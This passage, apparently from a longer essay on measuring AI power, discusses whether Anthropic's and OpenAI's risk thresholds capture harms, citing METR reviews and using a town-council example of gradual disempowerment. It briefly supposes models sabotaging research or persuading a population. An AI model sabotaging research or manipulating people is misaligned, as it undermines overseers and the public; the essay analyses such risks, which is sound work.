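On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both claims can be true, since one is about the company's research and the other is about a single model. If both are, the power to double the pace of AI progress seems to belong to Anthropic and its models together, and assessing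 Mythos 5.2 alone would miss it.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's research using non-public information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading METR's published findings, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Better evidence could reduce this uncertainty, since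 it is about how fast AI is improving and why, not about how important faster progress is.

With thresholds for dangerous abilities, a model that just reaches one gets extra weight even if it can do little else, while a model that falls just short of all of them gets none. We would object to this in a measure of overall power, but a company choosing safeguards may not need such a measure. It needs to know which dangerous abilities a model has more than how they add up, because blocking requests for help with weapons does little to stop a model from sabotaging research.

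### What the thresholds leave out

The thresholds are so high that they exclude some serious harms. T could cut off one town's water, which would be terrible for the residents but wouldn't destabilise global systems. Anthropic says that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society address other concerns.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its 2025 framework, explaining that the risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing, though he accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole. Lukes's account gives a further reason to worry about the omission, since he thinks power is most effective when it shapes what people want. A system that could persuade most of a country to accept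 whatever its operator did would have enormous power, even if it never caused a sudden disaster.

People can also lose influence through many small changes. Suppose a town council hands over twenty services to AI systems, one each year, and each handover slightly reduces the residents' say in how the town runs. As with the official's twenty inconveniences, a threshold applied to each change separately would miss the total. Adding up the losses might still understate the harm, because the last losses may matter more than the earlier ones. For example, while the residents have a say over the budget, they can use it to win back their say over planning.

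Kulveit and colleagues called this kind of slow loss *Gradual Disempowerment* in a 2025 paper. Heitzig and Potham cite that paper alongside other work arguing that automated decision-making can gradually disempower people.

The thresholds would probably miss such a process. Anthropic's research threshold concerns *fast* progress and *rapid* disruption, and its threshold for systems acting by themselves concerns sabotage, but the council could hand over every service slowly and openly. OpenAI's criteria allow for a slow harm if it is irreversible, but the harm must also be measurable, and it is hard to measure how much say residents have lost.

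OpenAI has since proposed thresholds based on general intelligence instead of particular harms, according to the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with sufficient ability to monitor its systems. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models, perhaps combined with other tests. Such thresholds could apply to a very intelligent system before anyone had identified a specific disaster it might cause. But they are based on intelligence, which is a means to power, and could miss a case in which the council hands its decisions to twenty unremarkable systems.

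It may also be that nobody gains the power the residents lose. Each system might control only one service, and some might not be agents. To assume that somebody must be keeping the residents powerless would be Dowding's "blame fallacy". So even if we weighed every system's abilities by the residents' interests, we might miss that the residents had lost control of their town. We would have to measure the residents' own power, as Heitzig and Potham's approach does. Their way of combining different people's power also implies that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to another.

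Whether we consider this loss of power harmful depends partly on what we count as an interest. If the systems run the town well, the residents may become healthier and richer, and after twenty years few of them may want a say in how it runs. We might then find that neither their welfare nor their preferences have suffered, unless we count having a say as something people need. Tarsney mentions the possible view that humanity losing its power would be catastrophic in itself. Someone who held this view would count the residents' loss of power as a harm even if every service had improved.

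We can check for such a loss by applying the formula with the residents as the holder. Suppose they give planning a weight of 50, and their chance of overturning a planning decision that most of them oppose falls from 0.4 to 0.1 when the council adopts a new system. Their power has fallen by 15, even if they have liked every decision so far.
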